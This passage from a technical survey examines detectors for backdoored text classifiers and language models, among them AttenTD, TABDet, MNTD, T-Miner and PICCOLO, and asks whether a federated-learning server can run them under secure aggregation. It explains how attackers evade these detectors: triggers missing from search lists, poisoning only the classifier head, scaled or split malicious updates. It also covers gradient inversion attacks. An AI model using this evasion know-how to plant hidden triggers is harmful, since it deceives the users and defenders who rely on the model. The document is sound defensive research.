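2. Combine the five words with the strongest effect into phrases, because one word of a longer trigger may not activate the backdoor.
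3. Insert each surviving word or phrase into the clean sentences and look for heads whose focus drifts to it. If there are any, flag the model.

The 90% presumably applies to the sentences of one class, since a trigger cannot flip sentences the model already assigns to the target class.

The third step is meant to separate triggers from ordinary words that happen to fool a clean model. T-Miner's outlier test has the same purpose but uses the last hidden layer instead of attention.

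AttenTD cuts every sentence off at 16 tokens. For models trained on IMDB, Yelp or Amazon reviews, $\alpha$ is 0.4 and $\beta$ is 15, so at least 7 of the 16 tokens must focus on the inserted word in at least 16 sentences. For SST-2 models, $\alpha$ is 0.15 and $\beta$ is 4, so 3 of 16 tokens in 5 sentences are enough. Lyu and colleagues explain the lower thresholds by the length of SST-2 reviews, which are much shorter and average nine words. This explanation is not entirely convincing, because the sentences that AttenTD feeds to the model apparently come from IMDB whichever model is being inspected. Because the thresholds differ, the defender also needs some idea of what the model was trained on to choose the right ones.

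The defender needs white-box access to read the attention weights, though AttenTD uses no gradients and trains no model of its own. The first step alone runs the model on 5,486 × 80 = 438,880 sentences. These sentences are short, but the total computation is still large for checking one model.

The method also assumes a sentiment classifier based on BERT. For another task, the defender would need a new word list, because a word with neutral sentiment can be strongly associated with a class in that task. "Stadium" is neutral in a film review, for example, but a news classifier would reasonably associate it with sport. Finally, the trigger has to be something the defender can insert into a sentence, and the word list has to contain it or something with a similar effect.

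### Accuracy of 94% to 97%

AttenTD's accuracy was 0.97 on the IMDB models, 0.95 on SST-2, 0.94 on Yelp and 0.97 on Amazon. The four rival methods, T-Miner and three detectors from image classification, reached at most 0.73. AttenTD's accuracy on IMDB varied only from 0.93 to 0.97 across three designs of the small classifier on top of BERT.

Lyu and colleagues also report AUC, and every value matches the accuracy to two decimal places. This is expected from a detector that outputs only yes or no. With a single cut-off, AUC is the average of the share of backdoored models caught and the share of clean models passed, which equals the accuracy when half the models are backdoored. The AUC figures therefore add no information about how well AttenTD ranks models.

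### The triggers probably came from the search list

The main weakness of this evaluation is how Lyu and colleagues chose the triggers. According to their appendix, they drew the triggers at random from 1,450 neutral words and characters in the Subjectivity Lexicon, a published list of words labelled by sentiment. The 5,486 words that AttenTD searches are also neutral and come from the same project's website. Lyu and colleagues do not say whether the search list contains every trigger, but the overlap is probably large.

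If a one-word trigger is on the list, AttenTD will try it. The backdoors in this study rarely failed, so the trigger will nearly always pass the 90% test. In that case, the results show that AttenTD can recognise a trigger it has been given, which is much easier than finding an unknown one. As with PICCOLO, an attacker can evade the search by choosing a trigger that isn't on the list.

The overlap also makes it hard to tell how much the attention check contributes. If few neutral words flip 90% of the sentences in a clean model, the first step could separate most of these models without looking at attention. Lyu and colleagues give no results for the search alone. Running AttenTD with and without its third step on models with triggers from outside the list could settle both questions.

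The same 1,375 models were used to study attention and to test the detector, so the thresholds may suit these models better than new ones. This is a smaller concern because the difference between backdoored and clean models persisted over a fairly wide range of thresholds.

### Backdoors that leave attention alone

A backdoor does not have to change attention. Lyu and colleagues' poisoned training changed both BERT and the classifier on top of it, but they point out that the TrojAI round 5 code they based theirs on poisoned only the classifier and left BERT unchanged. A model trained that way has the same attention weights as ordinary BERT, so training cannot have made any head's attention drift towards the trigger.

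Such a backdoor can still work because BERT's summary vector already contains information about which words are in the sentence, as Liu and colleagues showed in developing PICCOLO. AttenTD might find the trigger in its first step and then reject it in the third because no head's attention drifted to it. An attacker who knew the method could plausibly exploit this by training only the classifier. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who knows their algorithm may be able to evade it, but they did not test such an attack.

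### From attention to output scores

The same research group later moved away from attention. In *Task-Agnostic Detector for Insertion-Based Backdoor Attacks*, Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2024) introduced a detector called TABDet and compared it with AttenTD and PICCOLO on 68 sentence classifiers from TrojAI, 31 of them backdoored. AttenTD had an AUC of 0.60, PICCOLO 0.87 and TABDet 0.98. The researchers attribute AttenTD's result to noise and computational inefficiency.

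This test was harder than the original one because the models used RoBERTa, DistilBERT and ELECTRA, three relatives of BERT, and some triggers were whole sentences. AttenTD ran with its default settings, so the result does not show whether the architectures, the triggers or the thresholds caused the drop.

TABDet needs only output probabilities. It takes 62,599 five-word phrases from a corpus of Google Books and inserts each one into eight clean sentences at two positions, or about a million queries per model. For a sentence classifier, it records the log probability of each of the two classes, which gives 16 × 2 = 32 numbers per phrase. In a backdoored model, a few phrases make the probability of the correct label unusually low.

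The phrases don't have to include the exact trigger, because part of a trigger is often enough. In backdoored sentence classifiers, the full trigger reduced accuracy on the attacked class from 97% to 2%, and fragments of longer triggers reduced it to 20%. This gives TABDet an advantage over a detector that requires a candidate to flip 90% of the sentences.

TABDet then has to reduce roughly two million numbers per model to a short description. It summarises their distribution with histograms and with quantiles spaced closely at the two extremes, where the rare effects of trigger-like phrases appear. When Lyu and colleagues replaced this summary with simple averages, AUC on sentence classifiers fell from 0.98 to 0.49, presumably because averaging hides the effects of a few revealing phrases among thousands of irrelevant ones. The choice of phrases also matters, since a list of 24,267 two-word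 phrases gave an AUC of 0.78.

A small neural network uses the description to classify a model as clean or backdoored. Lyu and colleagues trained it on 210 labelled models, 102 of them backdoored, which makes TABDet closer to MNTD than to AttenTD. The defender doesn't need white-box access but does need a collection of example models. Li and colleagues also class TABDet as a supervised detector, and their objection to methods that depend on known clean models applies to it.

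In return, one TABDet detector can learn from several tasks together, because its summary has the same size whatever the form of the model's output. It reached an AUC of 0.93 on question answering, which none of the three older text detectors could handle, and 0.86 on labelling names, compared with 0.72 for PICCOLO. Training on all three tasks also improved its results on sentence classifiers, compared with the 0.92 it reached when trained on that task alone. TABDet still assumes that the attacker inserts the trigger into the text, and Lyu and colleagues say it cannot handle style-based triggers.

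### A strong signal that the search doesn't reach

In the doctoral dissertation *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models*, Lyu (2025), the first author of both papers, tested AttenTD on ten other kinds of attack. Each test used six clean and six backdoored BERT sentiment classifiers. The backdoored models were trained with a method that strengthens attention to the trigger, which should have made them easier for AttenTD to detect. But AttenTD's accuracy was 0.50 on seven of the attacks, the score a detector would get by labelling every model clean, and 0.67 on the other three.

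Lyu explains that AttenTD cannot generate complex or rare triggers that are missing from its word list. The triggers in these attacks included strings such as "cf" and "mn", mathematical symbols and a fixed sentence about watching a 3D film, which are all unlikely to be in a list of neutral English words. If the search never tries the trigger, the attention check has nothing to detect, even if the model would react strongly to that trigger.

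Two of the three attacks that AttenTD detected with an accuracy of 0.67 used a biblical writing style or an unusual sentence structure instead of inserted words. It would be surprising if AttenTD could detect these better than a rare word, and twelve models are too few to show that it can. An accuracy of 0.67 means eight correct verdicts out of twelve, and someone tossing a coin would get at least eight right about 19% of the time.

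Lyu's measurements suggest that a detector cannot avoid the search by looking for abnormal attention in ordinary text. On clean sentences, a token received an average attention weight of 0.039 in clean models and 0.040 in backdoored ones. The concentration of attention and the share that went to separators also looked similar. Abnormal attention appeared only when the trigger was present. In the 1% of heads that concentrated on it most, the trigger received an average weight of 0.89 in backdoored models and 0.21 in clean ones.

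Lyu proposes using abnormal attention to reconstruct the trigger, instead of only checking candidates from a fixed list, but leaves this to future work. The experiments also cover only classifiers. A model that writes free text has no single label to flip, so AttenTD's first step would need a different test.

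## When the server can read each client's update

In the simplest form of federated learning, the server can read every update it receives. It also has a copy of the global model $w_t$ that it sent out at the start of the round, so it can recover the weights of client $i$'s model by addition:

$$w_{i,t} = w_t + u_{i,t}.$$

The server can reconstruct a client's complete classifier by adding the client's update to the global model's weights. If a weight is 0.50 in the global model and the client's update is −0.03, the weight in the client's model is 0.47. The server can run the classifier because it knows the architecture and vocabulary, which it distributed. It therefore has white-box access to every client's model and could, in principle, run MNTD, T-Miner, PICCOLO and AttenTD on all of them. An alarm would also show which client's model was flagged.

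This doesn't work if clients keep some layers private, because the server then recovers only part of each model. An attacker may also scale up its update so that averaging doesn't dilute it, as Bagdasaryan and colleagues described. To replace the global model $w_t$ with a model $x$ when 100 clients have equal weight in the average, the attacker sends $100(x - w_t)$. The server then recovers $w_t + 100(x - w_t)$, which lies far beyond $x$ and may not classify anything sensibly. The detectors' original tests did not include models like this, but a server would hardly need a detector to notice such a large update.

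### What the detectors need and what the server has

| Requirement | MNTD | T-Miner | PICCOLO | AttenTD | Does the server meet it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | output scores, plus the embedding layer for text | weights, gradients, last hidden layer | gradients, internal summary vector | attention weights | Yes, for all four |
| Clean data | about 2% of the training set in most tests | none | up to 20 sentences per class | 80 sentences | Only for T-Miner, unless the server has its own data |
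| Model type | classifier, preferably with a known architecture | text classifier, but near chance on large transformers | text classifier or word labeller | BERT sentiment classifier | Depends on the task |
| Trigger type | similar to the invented attacks, though it also caught others | one to four words | mainly words on its list | words on its list, or short phrases made from them | Unknown, because the attacker chooses |
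| Time per model | 2.63 ms, after about 14 hours of preparation | 14.1 minutes, after 57 minutes of preparation | 279 to 513 seconds for sentiment transformers | no published time | Depends on the number of clients |

In some ways, the server is better placed than a customer who downloads a model. It chooses the architecture, so it avoids MNTD's difficulty with unfamiliar ones. It could also use $w_t$ as PICCOLO's optional clean model. The search would then look for words that affect the client's model but not the global model that client started from. But if an earlier attack had already put the backdoor into $w_t$, this comparison would steer the search away from the real trigger.

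The original papers tested the detectors on models trained outside federated learning, so the obstacles below are inferences from the papers' assumptions and results, not measurements on clients' models. Lian and colleagues list the defences tested in 19 studies of coordinated federated backdoors. They name none of these four detectors, but for one study they list only "15 defenses" without naming them.

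### Clean data

A server without correctly labelled examples cannot run MNTD, PICCOLO or AttenTD as published. It may well lack them, because organisations often choose federated learning to avoid collecting data. T-Miner would still run because it generates its own inputs, but it performs close to chance on large pre-trained transformers. A server with no data and a model the size of BERT therefore has no good option among the four.

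Many servers could probably get enough data for PICCOLO or AttenTD. For a two-class sentiment task, PICCOLO needs at most 40 sentences and AttenTD uses 80. A few employees could write that many in a day. Getting enough data would be harder for medical records or other material that requires expert labels.

MNTD needs more data, but some research on federated defences already assumes that the server has it. Fenaux, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Hammer and Anvil*, give the server a clean dataset for removing backdoors and suggest a size of perhaps 1% to 4% of all the training data. The data could come from public sources or volunteers, or a trusted client could act as the server. In their experiments the server has 2,000 examples, fewer than the average client's 2,400. They argue that the set can't be much larger, because a server with a large share of the data would not need federated learning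 to train a model.

Xu and colleagues showed with their substitute digits that public data doesn't have to match the clients' data exactly. Data from volunteers is riskier because some volunteers may be attackers. In *When Does Trust Help?*, a study of federated network intrusion detection, Tusar and Sazid (2026) keep the server's clean set separate from the clients' data. They criticise earlier evaluations, including an earlier version of their own, for drawing it from the client pool. For MNTD, a few triggered examples in the clean set could plant the attacker's backdoor in the supposedly clean shadow models. The meta-classifier might then learn to pass models with that backdoor.

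### Nearly a day of scanning per round

Suppose 100 clients take part in each round and the server has one graphics card. With the published times, scanning all their models would take:

- T-Miner: 100 × 14.1 minutes = 1,410 minutes, or 23.5 hours;
- PICCOLO: 100 × 279 seconds = 7.75 hours for DistilBERT and 100 × 513 seconds = 14.25 hours for GPT-2;
- MNTD: 100 × 2.63 milliseconds = 0.26 seconds, after preparation.

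Lyu and colleagues do not report how long AttenTD takes, but its first step alone would require running the clients' models on about 44 million short sentences per round.

T-Miner's 23.5 hours is also too low for current models, since it comes from the small classifiers in the original paper. In the TrojAI tests, T-Miner took 47 to 56 minutes per transformer, so 100 of them would take more than three days. Even at 23.5 hours per round, 500 rounds would take about 16 months.

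A server with 100 graphics cards could scan all the clients at once and finish in about 14 minutes, which is expensive but feasible for a large company. RepGuard, the defence that Tusar and Sazid propose, adds only 8 to 10 seconds to a training run of roughly four minutes with ten clients. It runs each client's model on clean data and compares the results with those of a model the server has trained.

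The server could save time by scanning a random ten clients per round, which would take T-Miner 2.35 hours. But an attacker who took part only once would then go unscanned nine times in ten, and Bagdasaryan and colleagues showed that a single round can be enough to plant a backdoor. The server could instead continue training while the scans run and return to an earlier global model if a scan finds a backdoor. That avoids the delay but discards all the training since the attack.

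MNTD is fast enough to scan every client's model, and the server can prepare it before federated training begins. But MNTD is sensitive to training length, and a client's model has had far more training by round 200 than by round 5, so the server might need to train new shadow models as the rounds progress. Training a reduced set of 256, at 12 seconds per model, would take 51 minutes each time.

Those 12 seconds are for a small digit classifier. Larger models pose difficulties besides time. Liu and colleagues found it hard to train a good meta-classifier for large transformers, and as far as they know, so did a few other TrojAI teams.

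### More false accusations than true ones

In its main test, T-Miner wrongly flagged 3 of 240 clean models, a false-positive rate of 1.25%. If one of the 100 clients is malicious, the expected number of false accusations per round is

$$99 \times \frac{3}{240} \approx 1.24.$$

Even if T-Miner also detects the attacker every time, more than half of the clients it flags are false positives, and in a round without an attacker all of them are.

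Three errors are too few to establish the rate precisely. A 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.3% to 3.6%, or 0.3 to 3.6 false accusations per round. The rate also depends on the task. All three errors came from the 40 clean restaurant-review models, and at that rate the server would falsely accuse about seven clients per round. PICCOLO wrongly flagged 19 of 264 clean models in TrojAI's sixth round, a rate that would also produce about seven false accusations per federated round.

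These errors would probably come in clusters, because all the clients in a round start from the same global model. Azizi and colleagues traced T-Miner's false alarms to words such as "delicious" that the classifiers strongly associated with positive reviews. If the global model has learned such an association, most clients' models will probably have it too. T-Miner might then flag nearly every client in one round and none in another, even if the average stayed at 1.24.

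A real backdoor can have the same effect. Once it is in the global model, honest clients will usually return a backdoored model, since a single round of training on clean data often won't remove the backdoor. A detector that works correctly would then flag honest clients. The server should scan $w_t$ before blaming any client. If $w_t$ already has a backdoor, the server has to search stored updates for the round in which it first appeared.

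MNTD produces a score instead of a list of suspicious phrases, so its false alarms depend on the threshold. The median cut-off in the released code would flag about 50 of the 100 clients. The server could instead rank the clients and examine those with the highest scores. AUC gives a rough estimate of how many of the 99 honest clients would score higher than the attacker. The average would be about three at MNTD's mean AUC of 97.1% and about eleven at the 89.23% it reached on film reviews. A shift that affects all the scores equally wouldn't change the ranking, but ranking can't show that a round contains no attacker.

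The harm from a false accusation depends on what the server does next. Leaving an honest client out of one round usually does little harm, unless that client has data nobody else has, but a permanent ban is much worse. If errors were independent and occurred at a rate of 1.25%, a server that banned clients the first time they were flagged would ban about 47% of honest clients by the time each had taken part in 50 rounds. Repeating the scan before banning anyone would help if the error came from T-Miner's random inputs, but less so if the model does react strongly to a word like "delicious".

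### Honest clients with unusual data

The false-positive rates above come from clean models that were much more alike than clients' models tend to be. For each task, the clean models that Xu and colleagues inspected had the same training data and settings, and differed only in their random starting weights. Azizi and colleagues also varied the training data, but only by using different random splits of one dataset. Clients in a federated round start from the same weights but train on different data. One client might have almost only positive reviews, and another might have reviews of a single restaurant.

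It isn't clear whether this would stop MNTD from working. MNTD can work with inaccurate models. In Xu and colleagues' test with substitute photographs, the shadow models were only 33.97% accurate on CIFAR-10, yet MNTD still worked fairly well. But the clean models in that test all came from one dataset, so the meta-classifier never had to distinguish a backdoor from the effects of an unusual dataset.

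For example, a client with mostly positive reviews may return a model that leans towards "positive" on almost any input, including MNTD's queries. A backdoor with "positive" as its target class could push the model's outputs in the same direction. The meta-classifier was not trained on honest models of this kind, so it might well flag the client's model as backdoored.

Clients also differ in how much they train. If each client goes through its data once, a client with 4,800 examples takes eight times as many steps as one with 600. In Qiu and colleagues' tests, a twofold difference was enough to reduce MNTD to chance. The effect might be smaller in federated learning, especially in late rounds, when all the clients start from a well-trained model and change it only slightly.

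A server could try to reproduce these differences in its shadow models by starting each one from the current global model and training it for one round on a deliberately unbalanced sample of the clean data. With 2% of CIFAR-10, it would have 1,000 images to sample from. This seems the most promising way to adapt MNTD, but the server would need new shadow models as the global model changes, and the original paper does not test this approach.

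T-Miner and PICCOLO have a related problem, because small datasets often contain accidental patterns. Suppose 20 of a client's 50 positive reviews mention a terrace and none of its negative reviews do. Its model may learn to treat "terrace" as strongly positive, and a detector could find that adding the word changes most predictions. The finding would be accurate, but nobody planted a backdoor. In early rounds, the global model may also be so poorly trained that many ordinary words change its predictions, as they did in the fragile spam filters that T-Miner flagged.

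Tusar and Sazid's experiments offer some indirect evidence that differences between clients do not necessarily make it useless to examine their models. They varied how unevenly the classes were distributed among ten clients and measured how often the backdoor worked in the global model. With the most uneven data, the attack success rate was 48% with RepGuard and 100% without a defence. With nearly even data, the rates were 94% and 98%. However, the results varied widely between runs, and the attack success rate does not measure how many honest clients a defence excludes. When RepGuard allows for two attackers among ten clients, it keeps only the six best-scoring clients, so it always drops at least two honest ones.

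They got worse results with P4P, another defence, which they rebuilt from its published description because the code was not public. On one dataset, the global model's average F1 score across classes was 0.275 with P4P and 0.296 with no defence. They suspect their version excluded honest clients with skewed data, but also blame missing details in the description. Neither P4P nor RepGuard searches for triggers, so these results only suggest what might happen with T-Miner or PICCOLO.

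### Backdoors divided among several clients

Scanning clients separately works only if at least one client's model contains a detectable backdoor. Attackers who control several clients may be able to avoid putting a detectable backdoor in any one model. Lian and colleagues describe an attack that shrinks each malicious update while keeping their sum the same.

A server that scans only the individual models could miss a backdoor split between two clients. Suppose adding $v$ to the sum of the updates would install a backdoor. Two attackers could send $v/2 + r$ and $v/2 - r$, where $r$ is any change they choose. The updates add up to $v$, but neither client's model has to respond to the trigger. Whether such an attack would fool these detectors is an open question.

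In a more common design, each attacker trains on one piece of the trigger. If the trigger is a phrase, this might even help the server, because each model would contain a shorter trigger, and T-Miner recovered short triggers much more completely than long ones. Lian and colleagues' experiments used image patches, so they don't show whether this would hold for text.

### Generative models and adapter updates

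All four detectors were built for classifiers, while much current federated work involves fine-tuning generative language models. These models are often too large for clients to send in full. Instead, each client leaves the pre-trained weights unchanged and trains small additional matrices, called adapters. In the widely used method LoRA (low-rank adaptation), client $i$ replaces a weight matrix $W_0$ with

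$$W_i = W_0 + B_i A_i,$$

apart from a fixed scaling factor. If $W_0$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. With a rank of 16, $B_i$ has 16 columns and $A_i$ has 16 rows, so together they contain only 131,072 weights, less than 1% as many. The client sends just these two matrices.

The server can still run the client's complete model when the client sends only adapters, because it has $W_0$ and can add the product of the two adapter matrices to it. The harder problem is that the model writes text and has no fixed set of classes, so T-Miner, PICCOLO and AttenTD have no short list of labels to test.

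If the clients are training the model to give one of a few fixed answers, the server can treat it as a classifier and scan it with PICCOLO. But PICCOLO did poorly in Li and colleagues' seven-class tests on Qwen3-4B. It is also slow. Scanning 100 clients' models would take 100 hours even at the speed it reached on the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B.

MNTD might be easier to adapt to free text. Xu and colleagues say that it can work with any differentiable model that computes numerical scores, and a language model computes a score for every possible next token. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, ten queries would produce 500,000 numbers, compared with 100 for a digit classifier. The server would also need a large collection of clean and backdoored adapters to train the detector, and the attacks invented for that collection would have to cover harmful replies as well as wrong labels.

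A detector such as PEFTGuard, which examines the adapters, seems better suited to these updates. It would still have to handle different matrices that represent the same change. Doubling every number in $B_i$ and halving every number in $A_i$ leaves their product unchanged, so a malicious client could alter the numbers the server receives without affecting how the model behaves. The server can avoid this by examining the product $B_i A_i$, but that is again a matrix with 16.8 million entries.

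## What masking hides from the server

A server can reconstruct a client's model only if it can read that client's update. Secure aggregation prevents the server from reading it. Each client adds random numbers, called masks, to its update before sending it, and the masks cancel when the server adds the updates. The server gets the sum, which is all that federated averaging needs.

Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2017) set out the best-known protocol in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning*. They designed it for phones, which often lose their connection during a round, and much of its complexity comes from handling these dropouts.

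### Masks that cancel in the sum

Masking works on whole numbers, so each client first multiplies its update by its weight in the average and rounds the result. *DisAgg* (2026), which presents a newer secure aggregation scheme, reports that this rounding reduces accuracy by almost nothing if the range of available numbers is large enough, for instance 2<sup>32</sup>. All arithmetic is modulo a fixed number $R$, so totals wrap round to 0 when they reach $R$, like the hours on a clock.

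Every pair of clients agrees on a random mask, which one client adds to its update and the other subtracts from its own. Suppose there are three clients, each update is a single number and $R$ is 1,000. The mask is 31 for clients 1 and 2, 58 for clients 1 and 3, and 12 for clients 2 and 3.

| Client | Update | Calculation | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 + 31 + 58 | 94 |
| 2 | 7 | 7 − 31 + 12 = −12 | 988 |
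| 3 | 90 | 90 − 58 − 12 | 20 |

The numbers sent add up to 1,102, which is 102 modulo 1,000. This equals the true total, 5 + 7 + 90, because each mask is added once and subtracted once.

The 94 alone could come from any update. If client 1's update is 5, its masks add up to 89. If the update is 400, they add up to 694, since 400 + 694 = 1,094, which wraps around to 94. Each update from 0 to 999 matches exactly one total for the masks, and all totals are equally likely. The same holds for the 988 and the 20. Client 3 happens to send the smallest number, although its update is by far the largest.

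Even together, the three numbers reveal only the sum of the updates. Updates of 50, 50 and 2 also add up to 102, and masks of 0, 44 and 938 would have turned them into the same 94, 988 and 20. For any three updates with this total, exactly 1,000 of the billion possible sets of masks produce these numbers, so the numbers give no evidence for one such set of updates over another.

A real update contains millions of numbers, and each needs its own mask. To avoid exchanging that much data, each pair of clients uses Diffie-Hellman key agreement to arrive at a single shared secret by exchanging public messages. The server relays these messages but cannot compute the secret from them. Both clients then feed the secret into a pseudorandom generator, which expands it into a mask for every number in the update.

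### When a client drops out

If client 3 loses its connection before sending anything, the server has only 94 and 988, which add up to 82 modulo 1,000. The true total of the two remaining updates is 12. The extra 70 comes from the masks 58 and 12, which client 3 would have cancelled.

To allow for this, each client first splits the secret key that generates its masks into shares and gives one to every other client. Any $t$ shares are enough to rebuild the key, and fewer reveal nothing about it. For $t = 2$, one can picture the key as the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis, and each share as another point on the line. Two points determine the line, but a line through a single point could cross the axis at any height. Larger thresholds use curves that take more points to determine. When client 3 disappears, $t$ of the surviving clients send their shares of its key to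 the server, which rebuilds the key, recomputes the two masks and subtracts 70.

But client 3 may only have been slow. If its 20 arrives after the server has recomputed the client's pairwise masks, the server can calculate 20 + 58 + 12 = 90, which is the client's update. A dishonest server could do the same by pretending that the client had dropped out. Each client therefore adds a second mask that it shares with nobody. If client 3's second mask is 400, it sends 420, and removing the pairwise masks gives 490 instead of 90.

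In general, client $i$ sends

$$y_i = x_i + b_i + \sum_{j>i} s_{ij} - \sum_{j<i} s_{ji} \pmod R,$$

where $x_i$ is its rounded update, $b_i$ its own mask and $s_{ij}$ the mask it shares with client $j$. Clients also distribute shares of the seed that generates $b_i$. At the end of the round, the server asks the survivors for shares of the key of each client that dropped out, and for shares of the seed of each client that delivered. An honest client never releases both for the same client. The server subtracts the masks it can now compute, which leaves the sum of the delivered updates.

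Dropouts make the protocol much slower, because the server has to regenerate every mask that a missing client shared with a remaining client. In a prototype with 500 clients and updates of 100,000 numbers, the server computed for 2 seconds when every client finished and 143 seconds when 30% dropped out.

### How many clients would have to collude

Bonawitz and colleagues prove that a server pooling its knowledge with fewer than $t$ clients can compute nothing about the other clients' updates beyond their sum. This version of the guarantee assumes that all parties follow the protocol but try to infer whatever they can from the messages.

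Clients need stronger precautions against a server that cheats. They sign their messages with keys that a trusted party has registered, so that the server cannot invent clients and collect the shares meant for them. In an extra round, clients also sign the list of survivors they have received. The threshold $t$ must satisfy $2t > n + c$, where $n$ is the number of clients and $c$ is the number that collude with the server.

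The condition follows from counting signatures. A cheating server would show different clients different lists of survivors to obtain both kinds of share for the same client, and each list needs $t$ signatures. An honest client signs only one list but a colluding client can sign two, so the server can collect at most $n + c$ signatures. With 100 clients, 33 of them colluding, that is 133, one fewer than two lists need at a threshold of 67. With this threshold, the sum contains the updates of at least 34 honest clients.

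No protocol that reveals the sum of the clients' updates can protect a client if all the others collude with the server. If clients 1 and 2 disclose their updates, which add up to 12, the server can subtract 12 from the total of 102 to get client 3's update, 90.

The guarantee also does not ensure that clients submit honest updates. Bonawitz and colleagues acknowledge that a client could submit double its real values, for example, although later schemes attach proofs to masked updates. Once masked, even a greatly scaled-up update looks as random as any other. Attackers therefore don't need to disguise their updates to get past filters that examine clients one at a time.

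### Random weights instead of a model

If the server added a masked update to the global model, every weight in the resulting network would be random. Suppose a weight is 0.50 and its update is −0.03. A client that rounds to four decimal places encodes the update as −300 before masking it. With $R = 2^{32}$, the masked result is equally likely to be any of about 4.3 billion values. When the server converts it back and adds it to 0.50, the new weight could be anywhere between roughly −215,000 and 215,000.

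Software can still run such a network, but the results are unrelated to the client's model. MNTD's ten queries would return 100 numbers, all determined by the masks. PICCOLO's gradients would be useless because they would lead to words that affect a random network. T-Miner would compare phrases in a meaningless hidden layer, and AttenTD would examine meaningless attention weights.

A better detector would not help. Let $D$ be any procedure that takes a masked update $y$ and decides whether to flag the client. With random masks, $y$ has the same distribution whatever the original update was, and therefore

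$$P\big(D \text{ flags } y \mid \text{backdoor}\big) = P\big(D \text{ flags } y \mid \text{clean}\big).$$

A detector that sees only masked updates and flags 5% of honest clients will also flag 5% of attackers. This is true at every threshold, so the AUC is exactly 0.5. Someone might fix T-Miner's failures on BERT and AttenTD's dependence on a word list, but this limit would also apply to any new detector. In practice the masks come from a pseudorandom generator, so the two rates may differ very slightly, but a detector would have to break the cryptography to use that difference.

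The server can test the sum, which may show that somebody contributed a backdoor but cannot show who did. If an attacker and an honest client exchanged their weighted updates, neither the sum nor the distribution of all the masked numbers would change, so the server cannot identify the attacker from a single round's messages. Lian and colleagues point out that most filters that run on a federated server have the same problem, because they too examine individual updates.

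### Encryption and noise

Homomorphic encryption can hide the sum as well. It lets a server add encrypted numbers without decrypting them to get an encrypted total. As a toy version, suppose the three clients add secret keys of 300, 500 and 250 to their updates and send 305, 507 and 340. Modulo 1,000, these add up to 152, which is compatible with any true total until someone reveals that the keys add up to 50. If only the clients can decrypt, the server may coordinate the entire training without ever having a readable global model. It then has nothing to scan, and any inspection is up to the clients, who need a readable model to train it.

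Who holds the keys determines what the server can read. *Efficient Dropout-resilient Aggregation for Privacy-preserving Machine Learning* (2022) describes a scheme in which all clients help generate the key and decrypt the result, and calls it impractical on a large scale. In a less demanding scheme, every participant holds the secret key, which reduces the privacy of individual gradients.

Differential privacy limits how much a result can depend on any one person's data, usually by capping the size of each update and adding random noise. Unlike a mask, the noise is small and doesn't cancel. A weight of 0.47 might become 0.48, and the model can still work. If clients send noisy updates without masks, the server can rebuild each client's noisy model and run all four detectors on it, though they might not work well. MNTD would probably need shadow models with the same noise, since even a change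 in training length can ruin its results.

The two methods are often combined. Google Research's *Distributed differential privacy for federated learning* describes a system for Smart Text Selection, an Android feature that predicts which text a user wants to select. The system combines noise with secure aggregation, so the protection is in place before the server sees any data. In such a system, masking would prevent the server from inspecting a client's model even if the noise were removed.

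### Why the server can't just switch masking off

A server could use its detectors again if it gave up secure aggregation, but it would then see the individual updates that the protocol exists to hide. Bonawitz and colleagues give the example of a phone keyboard that learns to predict the next word. An individual update can sometimes reveal words that the user has typed. With secure aggregation, the server can learn at most that at least one person in the round typed a word, but not who typed it.

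A trigger is also a word in some client's training data, and the protocol cannot distinguish it from a private word. It therefore cannot hide who typed a private word without also hiding who planted a trigger.

A detector's output can itself disclose information about a client's data. If T-Miner or PICCOLO flags a restaurant's model because of the word "terrace", the server learns something about that restaurant's reviews. In a model trained on hospital notes, the word might be a drug or a surname. MNTD returns only a score, but its method comes from property inference, and a server with enough access to run it could train another meta-classifier to detect some fact about the client's data. Limiting the detector's output to yes or no would help if an independent party ran it, but not if the server still held the weights.

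This conflict has already affected a Swedish pilot in which two healthcare providers trained a model to predict readmission after heart failure, as Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025) recount in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*. The Swedish Authority for Privacy Protection concluded that local model weights might contain sensitive information that an attack could expose. The project ended without an extension, despite its potential to improve care. Valadi and colleagues add that Swedish regulators have since become more favourable to federated learning, provided the risks are properly assessed.

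### What recent attacks recover from plain updates

How much an update reveals about the training data depends heavily on the model. In the simplest case, recovering the data takes one division. This works when the first layer is fully connected and each neuron adds up its weighted inputs and a constant called the bias, then outputs zero if the result is negative. For a single training example, the gradient of the neuron's weights is the input multiplied by some factor, and the gradient of its bias is the factor itself. If the input is (0.2, 0.7) and the factor is 3, the weight gradient is (0.6, 2.1) and the bias gradient is 3, so dividing the first by the second gives the input.

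This works only for neurons that a single example in the batch has activated. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi (2026), in *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning*, recover many more examples by subtracting each recovered one from the gradients. This leaves some neurons with only one example, which the attack can then recover. A server that only observed honest training recovered 94% to 100% of the pictures in batches of up to 128 from ImageNet, a large photograph collection. However, the attack as tested needs a fully connected first layer and the gradient of a single training step.

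*TIGER* (Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues, 2026) attacks transformers, so its results are more relevant to text classifiers. The gradient of an attention layer's weights is built from the vectors that represent the client's tokens, so it reveals which part of the vector space they lie in. The attack adjusts guessed embeddings until their vectors lie in that part, then picks the nearest real tokens. On Gemma 3, a generative model with 4 billion parameters, its ROUGE-1 score, which measures token overlap regardless of order, was 98.8% for a single 16-token text and 92.2% for a batch of eight. On EmbeddingGemma, which like BERT reads the whole text at once, it scored about 60% with as many as 16 texts in a batch.

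Noise weakened the attack but did not stop it. With a standard deviation of 0.001, which hardly affected the Gemma model's accuracy after fine-tuning, the attack still scored 71.1% for one text but only 19.4% for eight.

Valadi and colleagues found much less leakage from image models. They attacked five modern architectures trained on ImageNet, under conditions that favoured the attacker, with one picture per batch. They recovered a partly recognisable picture only from Swin-T, and adding a second picture to the batch defeated the attack. They conclude that reconstruction is improbable in modern image systems, at least if the attacker has no separate model of what the pictures look like. They leave open whether this applies to other kinds of data.

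These findings don't really contradict one another, since the studies used different networks and attacks. In their main experiments, the attacks use the gradient of one batch, but a client in federated averaging usually trains for many steps, which should make exact reconstruction harder. For text, the risk still seems high enough to justify masking, especially when batches are small. Even when reconstruction fails, an update may still reveal attributes and statistical properties of the data, as Valadi and colleagues note.

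### Secure aggregation in use

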